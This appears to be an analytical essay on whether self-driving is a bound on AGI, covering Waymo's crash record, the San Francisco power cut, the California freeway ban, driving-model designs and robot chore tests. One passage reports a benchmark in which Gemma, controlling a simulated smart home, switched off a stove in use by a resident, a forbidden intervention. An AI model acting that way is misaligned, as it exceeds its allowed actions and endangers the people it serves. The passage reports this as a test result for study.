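1. An AGI with human-level abilities ought to be able to drive a car at least as well as a person.
2. AGI therefore cannot arrive before fully self-driving cars do.
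3. Chris Urmson, who had led the Google project that became the robotaxi company Waymo, expected driverless cars to join the roads slowly, "over the next 30 to 50 years".
4. AGI is therefore at least 30 to 50 years away.

If the count starts in 2019, AGI could come no earlier than 2049. Brooks thought it would take much longer, because he considered driving "a very low bound" on human intelligence.

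### What the argument requires

In Brooks's argument, the ability to drive is necessary for AGI but not sufficient. He wrote that a self-driving car does not need human-level general intelligence. A car that could drive anywhere would therefore remove his reason for expecting AGI to take a long time, but it would not show that AGI had arrived.

The argument also needs Level 5, because a person can drive on roads that nobody has mapped or altered for them. Brooks told his readers that he meant Level 5. If Level 4 were enough, the bound would have expired in 2020, when Waymo opened its driverless taxi service in Phoenix to the public. Level 5 cars still do not exist, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's report *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Anyone who accepts the first step can therefore still say that AGI has not arrived.

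The third step is weaker. One of Brooks's readers pointed out that Urmson had also predicted small-scale services within five years, followed by 30 to 50 years of gradual spread. On that reading, Urmson was estimating how long driverless cars would take to become common, not when a car could first drive anywhere. Brooks replied that Urmson clearly meant Level 5.

The difference matters because Level 5 cars can be delayed for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Lidar and other sensors cost money, a large model may not fit on a car's computer, and regulators can keep a capable car off the road. If a laboratory had a model in a data centre that could drive any car connected to it, the public might see no sign of this for years, until somebody had paid for the sensors and a fast enough connection and obtained permits. So a lack of Level 5 cars on the roads is weaker evidence against AGI than a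 failed driving test would be.

Brooks went further and said that if AGI was a long way off, nobody could yet say anything sensible about its promises or threats. This doesn't follow, because AI that cannot drive could transform science or become dangerous well before any system meets his standard for AGI.

### The "AGI-complete" debate

Brooks was unsure whether Level 5 driving requires AGI. Some people call driving "AGI-complete", meaning that only a general intelligence could fully solve it. If they are right, Level 5 driving would be sufficient for AGI as well as necessary.

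People who think driving needs general intelligence argue mainly from rare events. The online essay *Is full self-driving an AGI-complete problem?* lists things that people might do to a driverless car, such as boxing it in, throwing paint at its cameras or posing as road workers to steal its cargo. It also lists hazards such as sinkholes and landslides. In each case, a car that only follows rules may do worse than a person who understands what is going on.

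One of Brooks's readers gave a more ordinary example. A 16-year-old on a first solo drive sees children playing football on a lawn. The ball rolls into the road and the teenager brakes, because a child may run after it. In winter the same children are building a snowman, and a snowball of the same size rolls into the road. The teenager drives over it, knowing that the children won't chase it.

Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought in 2019 that Tesla's half a million cars should be able to collect enough data to cover all such cases. François Chollet replied that no realistic amount of data covers everything a car can encounter. A made-up example shows why he might be right. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of strange event, each happening once in a billion miles. After 271 million miles, a fleet would have met only about a quarter of them (1 − e^−0.271 ≈ 0.24). Yet one or another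 of them would happen about once every million miles. Waymo's cars were driving over four million miles a week in February 2026, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), so they would meet one about four times a week.

There are two good replies. First, people don't handle many of these events well either, as a commenter on the essay noted. A driver may not know what to do, for example, when somebody stands in front of the car to delay it. Second, a car does not always need to understand an event to handle it safely. It can brake for the snowball as well as the ball and lose only a few seconds. Brooks himself expected early services to rely on this, with cars that could stop whenever they could not interpret a situation.

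Others argue that good sensors make driving easier for a robotaxi than for a person. Lidar measures distances that a person has to judge by eye, and a ring of sensors covers every direction at once. Driving also takes little planning. Jeff Schneider, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, said in a talk that "you really only have to look ahead a few seconds to drive well". He still thought rare events were the hard part.

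A car's sensors can detect where a ball is and how fast it is rolling, but not that a child may follow it. This limit matters more if safe driving often requires that kind of knowledge, and Waymo's record is some evidence of how often it does.

### Waymo's safety record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. These figures count crashes regardless of fault. By November the company was providing over half a million trips a week, according to a statement quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026).

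| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at a junction | 404 | 15 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| All types | About 1,023 | About 182 |

The last row shows the rates multiplied by the miles. Waymo did best in crashes that a driver can usually prevent by watching the road and obeying the signals. Its advantage was smallest in rear-end crashes, perhaps because careful driving cannot stop another driver from hitting the car from behind.

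Waymo builds the human benchmark from police crash records and estimates of how many miles people drive. It counts only passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, and it leaves out freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, since some districts are more dangerous than others. It also raises the human injury figure, because drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police.

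That second adjustment makes little difference to the result. Without it, the benchmark would be about 2.56 (3.77 × 0.68), and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. IIHS also found a large gap using its own method. It studied crashes from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles, and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, though the sample was small.

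The benchmark has several limits:

- It covers all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so it does not show how Waymo compares with a sober person who is paying attention.
- Waymo has not driven enough miles for a reliable comparison of deaths alone.
- The cities in the comparison get hardly any snow, and the benchmark does not adjust for time of day.
- A car that blocks a junction or enters a closed lane does not affect the rate unless there is a crash.
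- The cars had help from remote staff, so the rate describes the software and its helpers together.

Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a similar rate for its robotaxis. IIHS says that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* dismisses Tesla's service as a "facade" and ranks Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, a very distant second to Waymo.

### The San Francisco power cut

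On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Drivers there must treat a dark junction as if it had a stop sign at every entrance. Waymo's software included this rule, but its cars sometimes also sent a request to a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for an answer.

Waymo (2026) described what happened next in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. The first lights failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above the usual level, and staff fell behind. Some cars stood at dark junctions, adding to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m.

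Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, nearly two per car, though some had other causes, such as congestion. After over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may have needed to free them in a particular order, which is difficult when each car sends its own request for help.

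The cars had the rule for dark signals and could detect that the lights were off. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Asking for help can be a sign of good judgement, and Morris and colleagues count knowing when to ask among the metacognitive abilities that AGI needs. But in this case, engineers had programmed the cars to ask for help in the early days of the service. Brooks thought it looked like a debugging feature that Waymo should have made unnecessary before it had so many cars.

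The cars seem to have lacked an inference that most people would make without effort. After passing three dark signals, a person concludes that the power is out and expects the fourth to be dark too. Waymo responded with a system for marking a region as blacked out, which gives the cars that conclusion and reduces their requests. It also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals.

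The power cut also showed a weakness in relying on remote staff. On a normal day, cars need help at different times, so a small team can support a large fleet, but in a power cut hundreds of cars need help at once. Human drivers can all be puzzled at the same time too, but they don't have to wait for a shared team to help them.

### The freeway ban

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in November 2025. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master", as Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. Freeway traffic flows one way, with no junctions or pedestrians, but mistakes are more dangerous at high speed, and a car that cannot handle a situation cannot safely stop in its lane.

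On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between the cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Freedom Bunker. Waymo paused its freeway rides and recalled all 3,871 of its vehicles for a software fix. In its recall filing, Waymo gave two possible causes: the software might fail to recognise the construction zone, or it might put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. Freeway rides resumed in July.

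The fix did not work well enough. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were driving ahead of traffic to hold it back so that somebody could clear debris from the road. Video showed an officer swerving in front of the Waymo car to slow it down, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

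California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones (quoted in Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit on Route 101. It also stopped freeway rides in its other markets but continued to serve city streets.

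Waymo then filed two more recalls, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. One covers cars driving into closed freeway lanes, which Waymo was still working to fix. The other covers junctions where a person is directing traffic. Waymo had already sent its cars an update for that problem after a collision involving an officer directing traffic.

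The traffic break is an example of a problem that better sensors would not solve. Lidar can measure a patrol car's position and speed precisely, but a driver also has to realise that the officer is driving slowly to hold everyone back. At one point in the video, the Waymo car had its turn signal on, following the rule for changing lanes when it should not have been changing lanes at all.

Similarly, Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, said in WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) that a driverless car can identify everything on the road and make sophisticated judgements, but "many times, it can't understand context".

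These failures do not show that only AGI could drive on freeways. Construction zones are common, so engineers can collect plenty of examples, and the failures may reflect an unfinished product more than a missing kind of intelligence. People also drive into closed lanes, and Waymo's crash benchmark does not measure how often they do. Still, Waymo had a clear warning in May and almost six months to act on it. A person who had driven into a closed lane once by mistake would probably learn to recognise the next one much sooner.

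### Safe driving without common sense

Waymo argues on its safety page that its cars could not have such low crash rates without handling many of the challenges that people face in a lifetime of driving. That is true of challenges that often cause crashes, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. But a car can have a low average crash rate even if it cannot handle situations that occur once in a million miles, especially if it usually stops without hitting anything.

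Self-driving cars that crash much less often than people can still mistake a police operation for slow traffic, so a low crash rate on city streets is poor evidence of general intelligence. Most human crashes happen because somebody was tired, drunk, speeding or looking elsewhere, not because the driver lacked common sense. A machine can avoid those faults without understanding much about the world.

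It is less clear whether Level 5 requires AGI. The failures of 2025 and 2026 support the claim that rare events call for common sense, since in both cases the cars could detect the important objects but did not respond as a sensible person would. But engineers keep adding fixes for specific problems, and enough of these might make a car as good as a typical driver almost everywhere. If the number of new kinds of failure per million miles keeps falling as Waymo enters new cities and climates, narrow software may be enough, but the case for general intelligence gets stronger if each new place keeps producing new kinds of failure.

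### How often people help

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles use remote assistance. All seven refused to give a figure, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, said only that the frequency "varies" (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*).

Waymo told the senator in its reply that about 70 remote workers were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of over 3,000 cars. The workers do not watch the cars continuously. A car's software sends them a question, usually gets an answer within seconds, and can reject the advice. Waymo said that in the vast majority of cases the software resolves the question before a person answers.

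Seventy workers on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo was running about 400,000 trips a week, so the workers could spend an average of at most roughly 106 seconds on each trip. The average trip accounted for about ten miles of driving, including miles with no passenger, so people cannot have been steering the cars remotely.

But 106 seconds is enough for about ten answers of ten seconds each. Human Progress (2026) argued that with so few workers, the cars must handle the vast majority of situations without asking for help. The staffing figures are consistent with that, but also with several requests per trip. Waymo could resolve this by publishing the number of requests per thousand miles and the share that changed what the car did.

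Companies also give their cars different kinds of remote help. Tesla told Markey's office that its remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, which is teleoperation. Waymo said it does not use remote drivers. Its staff have a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February they had used it only in training.

Remote workers can introduce mistakes as well as correct them. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. To avoid that mistake, the car would have needed better judgement than the worker advising it.

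Some of the help that people give driverless cars has little to do with intelligence. Brooks reports that Waymo pays gig workers around $20 for jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open. An AGI driving the same car would also need this help, because the car has no arm to close the door with.

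## Whether self-driving software is specialised

A car's careful braking could come from thousands of hand-written rules or from a model that learned about the world from books and video before it learned about roads. Training one model to run many machines may produce something general, whereas building a separate program for every kind of machine produces what Adams and colleagues call a "big switch statement".

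### One scene in three designs

Developers have built driving software in three main ways. Each would respond differently if the ball in the earlier example rolled into the road from between two parked cars while the child chasing it was still out of sight.

The oldest design is a chain of separate programs. Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *EMMA*, a paper from Waymo, list perception, mapping, prediction and planning as its main parts. The chain would work through the scene like this:

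1. Perception programs find the objects in the sensor data and label them as two parked cars and a small moving object. A detailed map supplies the lanes and kerbs.
2. A prediction program estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. It expects the ball to cross the lane.
3. A planning program chooses a path and speed that keep clear of those positions.
4. A control program turns the plan into braking and steering.

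The child is not on the list of objects, so none of the later programs can respond to the child. Engineers could add a rule that a ball may mean a child, but only if they think of it. The chain does make mistakes easier to trace, because engineers can check each program's output separately.

An end-to-end driving model replaces the chain with one trained network that turns sensor data into a driving path. It often learns by imitating recorded drives, so nobody has to define a category for balls. If enough of the recorded drivers slowed down for balls, the network may copy them, including the extra caution they took with children in mind. If the recordings contain almost no balls, it may hardly slow down at all. The Nvidia paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes such models as fragile in rare, dangerous situations, where they have few examples to learn from.

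In the newest design, developers take a vision-language model, a foundation model for images and text, and train it further on driving. The model's earlier training data probably included many mentions of balls and running children, in stories and safety advice. If the model outputs movements as well as words, researchers call it a vision-language-action model.

EMMA, the model in Hwang and colleagues' paper, can write out its reasoning before it plans. It describes the scene, gives the coordinates of the important objects, describes what they are doing and may do next, and picks one of 12 types of driving decision. It then writes the car's path as a list of coordinates. When describing what objects may do next, EMMA could write that a child may follow the ball.

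This written reasoning improved EMMA's planning by up to 6.7%, of which the description of behaviour contributed one percentage point. These figures are averages over many drives, so we can learn little from them about the rare scenes where such an inference matters most.

### What the companies have built

Waymo's current system has features of all three designs. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the system's foundation model takes in the scene through two parts. One combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. The other is a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, and fine-tuned on driving. If a vehicle ahead is on fire, the vision-language model can signal that the car should turn round or take another route, even if there is room to pass.

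Waymo trains the parts of its system together, as in an end-to-end model. But like the old chain, the system also explicitly lists objects and road features so that other software can check them. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness, so Waymo uses them only for hints. Detailed maps are now one more input, a kind of memory that the car compares with what its sensors detect.

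The full model is too big to run in a car. Waymo uses it as a "teacher" to train smaller "student" models, a technique called distillation. The student models run in the car, and separate safety software checks every path they generate against physical limits and traffic law.

EMMA, a simpler research model, used cameras, the car's recent movements and a route instruction, but no lidar or detailed map. Hwang and colleagues measured how much Gemini's general training helped on nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives. A version that started from random settings missed the human driver's actual position by an average of 0.37 metres over the next three seconds. The version that started from Gemini missed by 0.32 metres, and extra training on Waymo's own drives reduced this to 0.29. General training therefore helped only modestly, and the test drives were short and fairly simple. Waymo noted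 at the time that EMMA could process only a few image frames and needed a lot of computing power.

Nvidia publishes its Alpamayo driving models for other companies to download and adapt. The latest, *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), starts from Cosmos 3, a general model of physical scenes. Like Waymo's full model, it is a teacher, used to train smaller "student" models that run in cars. In a test with seven cameras, it needed over 70 gigabytes of memory, more than the 64 gigabytes in the car computer that Nvidia makes for the students. Nvidia expects the first production cars with Alpamayo students around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

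| System | Broad training | Driving data | What runs in the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's foundation model | Gemini, for the vision-language part | Human-driven and driverless trips; no total given | Student models and safety software |
| EMMA | Gemini | 203,117 hours for planning | Nothing; it is a research model |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | Cosmos 3 | About 115,000 hours | Student models that developers make from it |

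EMMA's 200,000 hours of video is about twice the time a 17-year-old has spent awake and 10,000 times the 20 hours of practice in LeCun's comparison. But Waymo used only one moment from each 30-second clip, so EMMA trained on about 24 million separate moments rather than continuous video. The totals also leave out what Gemini and Cosmos 3 had already learned, so hours alone cannot give a system's skill-acquisition efficiency.

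Tesla is the best-known user of the end-to-end design. Elon Musk said in 2024 that version 12.5.5 of its Full Self-Driving software used "end-to-end neural nets" to turn camera images into driving decisions, according to techyes' *Waymo google gemini llm ai robotaxi* (2024). Tesla trains its software on recordings from its customers' cars. A network can be end-to-end with or without broad training beforehand, so Musk's description does not show whether Tesla's network had any.

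Companies also use general models to build simulators. Waymo (2026) built its simulator on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. A world model predicts or generates how a scene will change. Genie 3 learned from a large and varied collection of videos, and Waymo then trained it further to produce the camera and lidar data that its cars would record. The simulator can generate things Waymo's cars might never meet in ordinary driving, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Wayve, a British developer of driving software, has its own world model for making synthetic driving data, and Tesla has said it built a similar simulator, Transport Topics reports.

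### What the software can be asked to do

One test of specialisation is the range of tasks people can give a system. Nvidia calls Alpamayo 2 Super a "multi-task driving foundation model" in *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*. The model can plan a path, answer questions about a traffic scene, locate objects in an image, label recordings and help evaluate smaller driving models. All these tasks concern driving, and the only movement it can plan is a car's path over the next 6.4 seconds.

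The reasoning examples that Nvidia used to train the original Alpamayo model have the same limit. People who labelled the recordings could give any relevant cause for what the car did, such as a ball or an unseen child, but they had to choose its action from 15 driving decisions, including yielding, changing lanes and pulling over.

Hwang and colleagues call EMMA a "generalist", but they mean that it handles a wide range of tasks within driving. Waymo describes its own foundation models as "specialized". By this test, the driving systems are narrow even when they were built from broader models.

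Companies have good reasons to keep self-driving software narrow. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that a car cannot simply try again after a mistake. He considers it risky to rely on a single end-to-end system. A specialised system is also easier to shrink to fit a car's computer. The sale of specialised driving software is therefore weak evidence that a general system could not drive.

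Two of Nvidia's results differ on whether general or specialised training works better. On a test of reasoning about unusual driving scenes, Nvidia lists OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 at 0.502 and Alpamayo 2 Super at 0.433. On another set of driving questions, *Cosmos 3* (2026) reports 79.3 for the largest Cosmos 3 model and 47.2 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. This may be because specialised training helps most with familiar kinds of question, while broad knowledge helps more with unusual ones. Neither test involved steering a car, so GPT-5.5's higher score does not show that it could drive.

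### Whether driving data improves anything else

If learning to drive also makes a model better at other tasks, it has learned something more general than driving. There is clear evidence that learning one part of driving can help with others. When Hwang and colleagues trained EMMA to plan paths, detect objects and trace lanes together, it matched or beat versions trained on only one of those tasks.

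*MiMo-Embodied* (2025), from the Chinese phone and car maker Xiaomi, describes a single vision-language model tested on 12 driving benchmarks and 17 robot benchmarks. Xiaomi trained the model on robot tasks first, then added driving, and the paper reports "strong positive transfer" between the two fields. The robot benchmarks cover skills such as finding the part of an object to grasp, choosing the next step in a chore and judging where things are in a room. They test reasoning about these tasks, not control of a moving arm. The result therefore suggests that learning about driving can help a model reason about robot tasks, but it does not show that driving skill helps a robot carry them out.

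In experiments with Cosmos 3, Nvidia's researchers trained one network on the motions of cars, cameras, robots and people's heads and hands. They all share the main network, but each type has its own input and output layers, because a car's path and a robot hand's movements are described by different sets of numbers.

The researchers trained the network on pairs of data types to find out which ones help each other, keeping the amount of practice on the target task the same. Adding car data improved its predictions of what a moving camera would show next from 11.96 to 12.82 decibels, where higher numbers mean a closer match to the real video. Data from a Google robot helped almost as much, raising the score to 12.75. The benefit may therefore come from extra examples of moving scenes rather than from driving itself. The two tasks were also already similar, because a car's cameras are moving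 cameras. The car task only required the network to work out from a video which path a car had taken, not to drive.

Training on the whole mixture also gave Cosmos 3 a head start with a new robot arm:

| Training steps on the new arm's tasks | Success with mixed motion training | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 24.6% | 0.0% |
| 1,000 | 91.4% | 73.8% |
| 2,000 | 97.4% | 95.2% |

The head start had nearly vanished by 2,000 steps. More importantly, the mixture contained both robot and car data, so this comparison cannot show that the car data helped.

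Researchers have mostly tried to transfer skills between machines that are more alike than a car and a robot arm. *π0.7* (April 2026) reported that a robot model could do some tasks on robots for which it had no training data on those tasks, but its experiments transferred skills only between robots. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) describes transfer as especially difficult between fundamentally different machines, such as a fixed arm and an arm on a moving base. A car and a robot arm differ even more than those two, because a car has no arm.

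Transfer between cities and between types of vehicle would be a more modest sign of generality. Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2 Super can work with varying numbers of cameras, which should make it easier to move them from one car model to another. Nvidia has also published driving data from 25 countries and more than 2,500 cities, but variety in the data does not measure transfer. To measure it, engineers would have to train a model in some cities, test it in cities that were not in its training data, and compare the results with those of a model trained in both. The same experiment with cars and lorries would show whether a model had learned about traffic in general or only about how one vehicle moves through it.

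### Taking up a new task without retraining

A human driver can follow the blue van or park where the ground looks dry when a passenger asks, without extra training. The newer Alpamayo models can do a little of this. They accept written navigation instructions and answer questions that nobody wrote in advance. But they could not follow an instruction to pick up a ball, because they cannot output hand movements.

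New driving skills usually require retraining too. Waymo's software searches its cars' trips for poor driving. The company then generates examples of what the car should have done, trains the models on them, tests the results in simulation and updates the fleet. This can improve thousands of cars at once, but the learning takes place in the company's development process rather than in the car. That may be partly why Waymo's cars kept entering closed freeway lanes.

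Cosmos 3 can do very different jobs, but only after developers train it further for each one. People need practice too, so it would be unfair to expect a general system to need none. But it should need only a little, and only to learn the new skill. Engineers should not have to give it a new set of outputs first.

### Musk's claim about Tesla and AGI

On 4 March 2026 Elon Musk wrote on X that Tesla would be among the companies to develop AGI, and suggested it could be the first to do so in a humanoid robot. Kanchwala (2026), in *Elon Musk Claims Tesla Will Be Among First to Achieve AGI*, explains the reasoning. Millions of Tesla cars record the physical world as they drive, which gives the company data that laboratories working with text and images cannot easily copy. Tesla's robot, Optimus, also uses the AI infrastructure the company built for its cars.

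Cars and robots might share three things that bear on the claim. They share methods if engineers build and train them in similar ways, training if data from one improves the other, and a model if a single trained network can do both jobs.

Self-driving software is known to share methods with other AI systems. Waymo researchers built a system that forecasts traffic much as a language model writes sentences, with small movements in place of words. Vanhoucke explains in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* that the system's performance improved with more data and a larger model. Nvidia based part of the original Alpamayo model's path planning on a technique from a robot model. Tesla could similarly reuse its data centres, simulator and experience of fitting large networks into small computers, though these would be advantages for the company rather than abilities of an AI system.

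Some evidence supports shared training, mostly from Cosmos 3 and MiMo-Embodied. The evidence is strongest that broad training helps with driving later, as when EMMA started from Gemini. Musk's argument depends on the reverse, that driving data helps a robot do physical work, and the Cosmos 3 experiments don't isolate that effect.

Recordings of driving also contain no examples of gripping objects. Nvidia describes a car's actions only by the car's movement, but a robot's by the movement of its viewpoint and hands and the state of its grip. A robot doing housework has to touch things constantly, which a good driver avoids. A robot could still learn about distance, motion and people's behaviour from driving video, which would help it cross a busy room but not wash a glass.

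None of the systems described here is a single model that has both driven a car on public roads and done physical work as a robot. *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* (2026) describes one world model that generates videos of robot work, driving and indoor navigation, but generating a video of a task is different from doing it. Nvidia has made both a driving model and a robot-arm model from Cosmos 3, but it started from versions of different sizes and trained them further, so the results are two closely related but separate specialised models. Nvidia also states that Alpamayo shares no components with GR00T, its main line of robot models.

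Tesla is well placed to test Musk's reasoning. It could train two copies of a robot model on the same robot data, add its driving recordings to one copy's training, and give both copies chores in homes new to both. If the copy with driving data needed much less practice to learn each chore, it would have learned something general about the physical world from that data. Tesla's lead in driving data would give it little advantage in building a general-purpose robot if both copies learned equally fast.

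## What robots can do in unfamiliar homes and gardens

Most home robots vacuum floors or mow lawns. Robots that handle household objects are much less advanced. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) judged how well the best robots available in February 2026 could do six chores.

| Chore | Rating | What robots had done | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
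| Folding basic laundry | Validated in the lab | Folded T-shirts and shorts with 95% success, and harder items such as jeans with 75% | Commercial use on a full range of clothes |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in the lab | Put things away and made beds in new homes | Reliable success at the first try |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits | Loaded dishwashers and wiped counters | One robot that does the whole job |
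| Taking out the rubbish | Significant limits | Carried a bag out of a building | Taking the bag out of its bin and closing it |
| Watering plants | Significant limits | Poured from a watering can, with spills | New plants and new places |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research | Fried meat, made a sandwich | A whole pasta dish or salad; new recipes from a few demonstrations |

The robots were typically two to ten times slower than people. Rivière and Denain don't consider this the main problem, because a robot can fold laundry while its owner is out. They are more concerned about transfer, meaning how well a robot handles homes, objects and tasks it was not trained on. A factory owner can arrange the building around a robot, but a home robot needs to handle new objects, such as a new duvet, without being retrained.

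### How to tell generality from rehearsal

Rivière and Denain report that one company's robots folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial customers in three months, and that 99% met the quality standard. This reliability is impressive, but the towels were simple and uniform, so the result is weak evidence of how the robots would handle a family's laundry.

Five questions help to separate general ability from rehearsal:

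- Was the home absent from the training data?
- Were the objects new as well?
- Was the chore new, or had developers trained the robot to do it?
- Did the testers count every attempt, including the failures?
- Did the robot work without a person's help, on the spot or from a distance?

*HomeLoop* (2026) tested Gemma, one of Google's AI models, in a simulation of a robot working with smart-home devices. Gemma passed 42.0% of 174 combinations of home and task in ten additional homes, compared with 60.3% for the same tasks in the main house. A scripted program had completed all 174, so the tasks were possible. *HomeLoop* tried one cooking task in eight of the homes, and in seven of them Gemma switched off the stove while a resident was using it, which was forbidden. Gemma made no forbidden interventions in the main house.

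New chores can be harder for a robot than new rooms. The *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) lists results for four robot models on RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, in kitchens where they had trained. The best model, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, succeeded at 80.2% of simple tasks and 57.1% of multi-step tasks that it had seen in training, but only 32.1% of multi-step tasks that it had not. Some of the unseen tasks may simply have been harder, though.

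A video that doesn't mention remote control is weak evidence that the robot acted alone, because companies may not disclose human help. In his yearly review of his predictions, Brooks has a category for technology that seems to work without people but relies on humans "in the loop that the companies never disclose".

### Tests in homes absent from training

In April 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence described a vision-language-action model in *π0.5*. The company tested it only in places that were not in the training data, using mock homes for repeatable comparisons and three real homes for the most realistic test. According to Rivière and Denain, the model was trained on data from around 104 homes, and it performed almost as well as a version trained in the test environments. It could put clothes in a laundry basket and make a bed, though often not at the first try. Wang and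 Sun based their conclusion that robots coped better with new surroundings than with new tasks partly on this model.

Its successors have gone further. Rivière and Denain report that π0.6 folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. *π0.7* describes a model that follows open-ended instructions in unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms, and can learn to use an unfamiliar appliance through coaching. In one case, a person talked the robot through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, one step at a time. Developers can then use such coaching to train the part of the system that chooses the next step, after which the robot does the job alone. People often learn to use appliances in much the same way, but without a separate round of training afterwards.

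The largest test in real homes came from Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, which published results for its model Helix 2.5 on 17 September 2026. The company took its robot to 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area where it had collected no data. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) gives the rules for the three chores:

- To tidy a living room, the robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, taking no more than a minute per toy.
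- It had to fold each towel within three minutes, with the four corners no more than about an inch apart.
- To make a bed, it had to move the pillows and both corners of the duvet into the top third of the bed and leave the cover smooth. It had a minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet.

Figure set these rules before the trials and gave no partial credit. A trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. If the trials were independent, chance could move that figure by about 5 percentage points either way. The uncertainty is probably larger, because each home had 14 trials on average and one awkward room could cause several failures.

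The homes and objects were new to the robot, but Figure had already trained it to do all three chores in other places, using a separate fixed version of the model for each chore. Before that, Figure had trained the model on Index, its collection of recordings of human behaviour. A version with the same design and chore data but no Index training succeeded in only 9% of trials. Ifeng's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) adds that the previous model, Helix 02, had needed data from the place where it would work. Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's success rate with half as much data for each chore.

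This is good evidence that broad experience of human behaviour helps a robot in new homes, but the amount of experience is enormous. People record everyday activities for Index with a phone app and wearable cameras, adding about 35 minutes of video every second, according to *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, a column by Levi in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. At that rate, Index gains as many hours of video in two days as a 17-year-old has spent awake. The result is therefore much less impressive by Chollet's measure, which divides skill by experience, than by success rate alone.

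Figure also ran the evaluation itself. The company cautions that general humanoid robotics is not a solved problem, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

### The arithmetic of long chores

A chore has many steps, and one mistake can ruin the result. If the steps are independent and a robot succeeds at each with probability p, it completes all n steps with probability pⁿ.

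| Success at each step | All 20 steps | All 61 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 4% |
| 98% | 67% | 29% |
| 99.5% | 90% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 94% |

The last column matches a well-known demonstration in which, according to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes without human intervention. The Decoder's *figure ai shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* reports that this took 61 consecutive actions, and notes that Figure did not give an error rate or say how many attempts it needed. A robot that was 98% reliable at each action would complete all 61 about once in every three or four attempts. Its makers could film a perfect run in an afternoon even though it would leave a household's dishes unfinished most evenings.

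If the Helix 2.5 robot's success rate at tidying 14 toys equalled its overall rate of 56%, then by the same arithmetic it would have been about 96% reliable with each toy. The version without Index, at 9%, would have been about 84% reliable. Only a moderate improvement with each toy would thus have produced a sixfold improvement in the whole chore. Raising reliability with each toy to 99.5% would bring the success rate for the whole chore to 93%.

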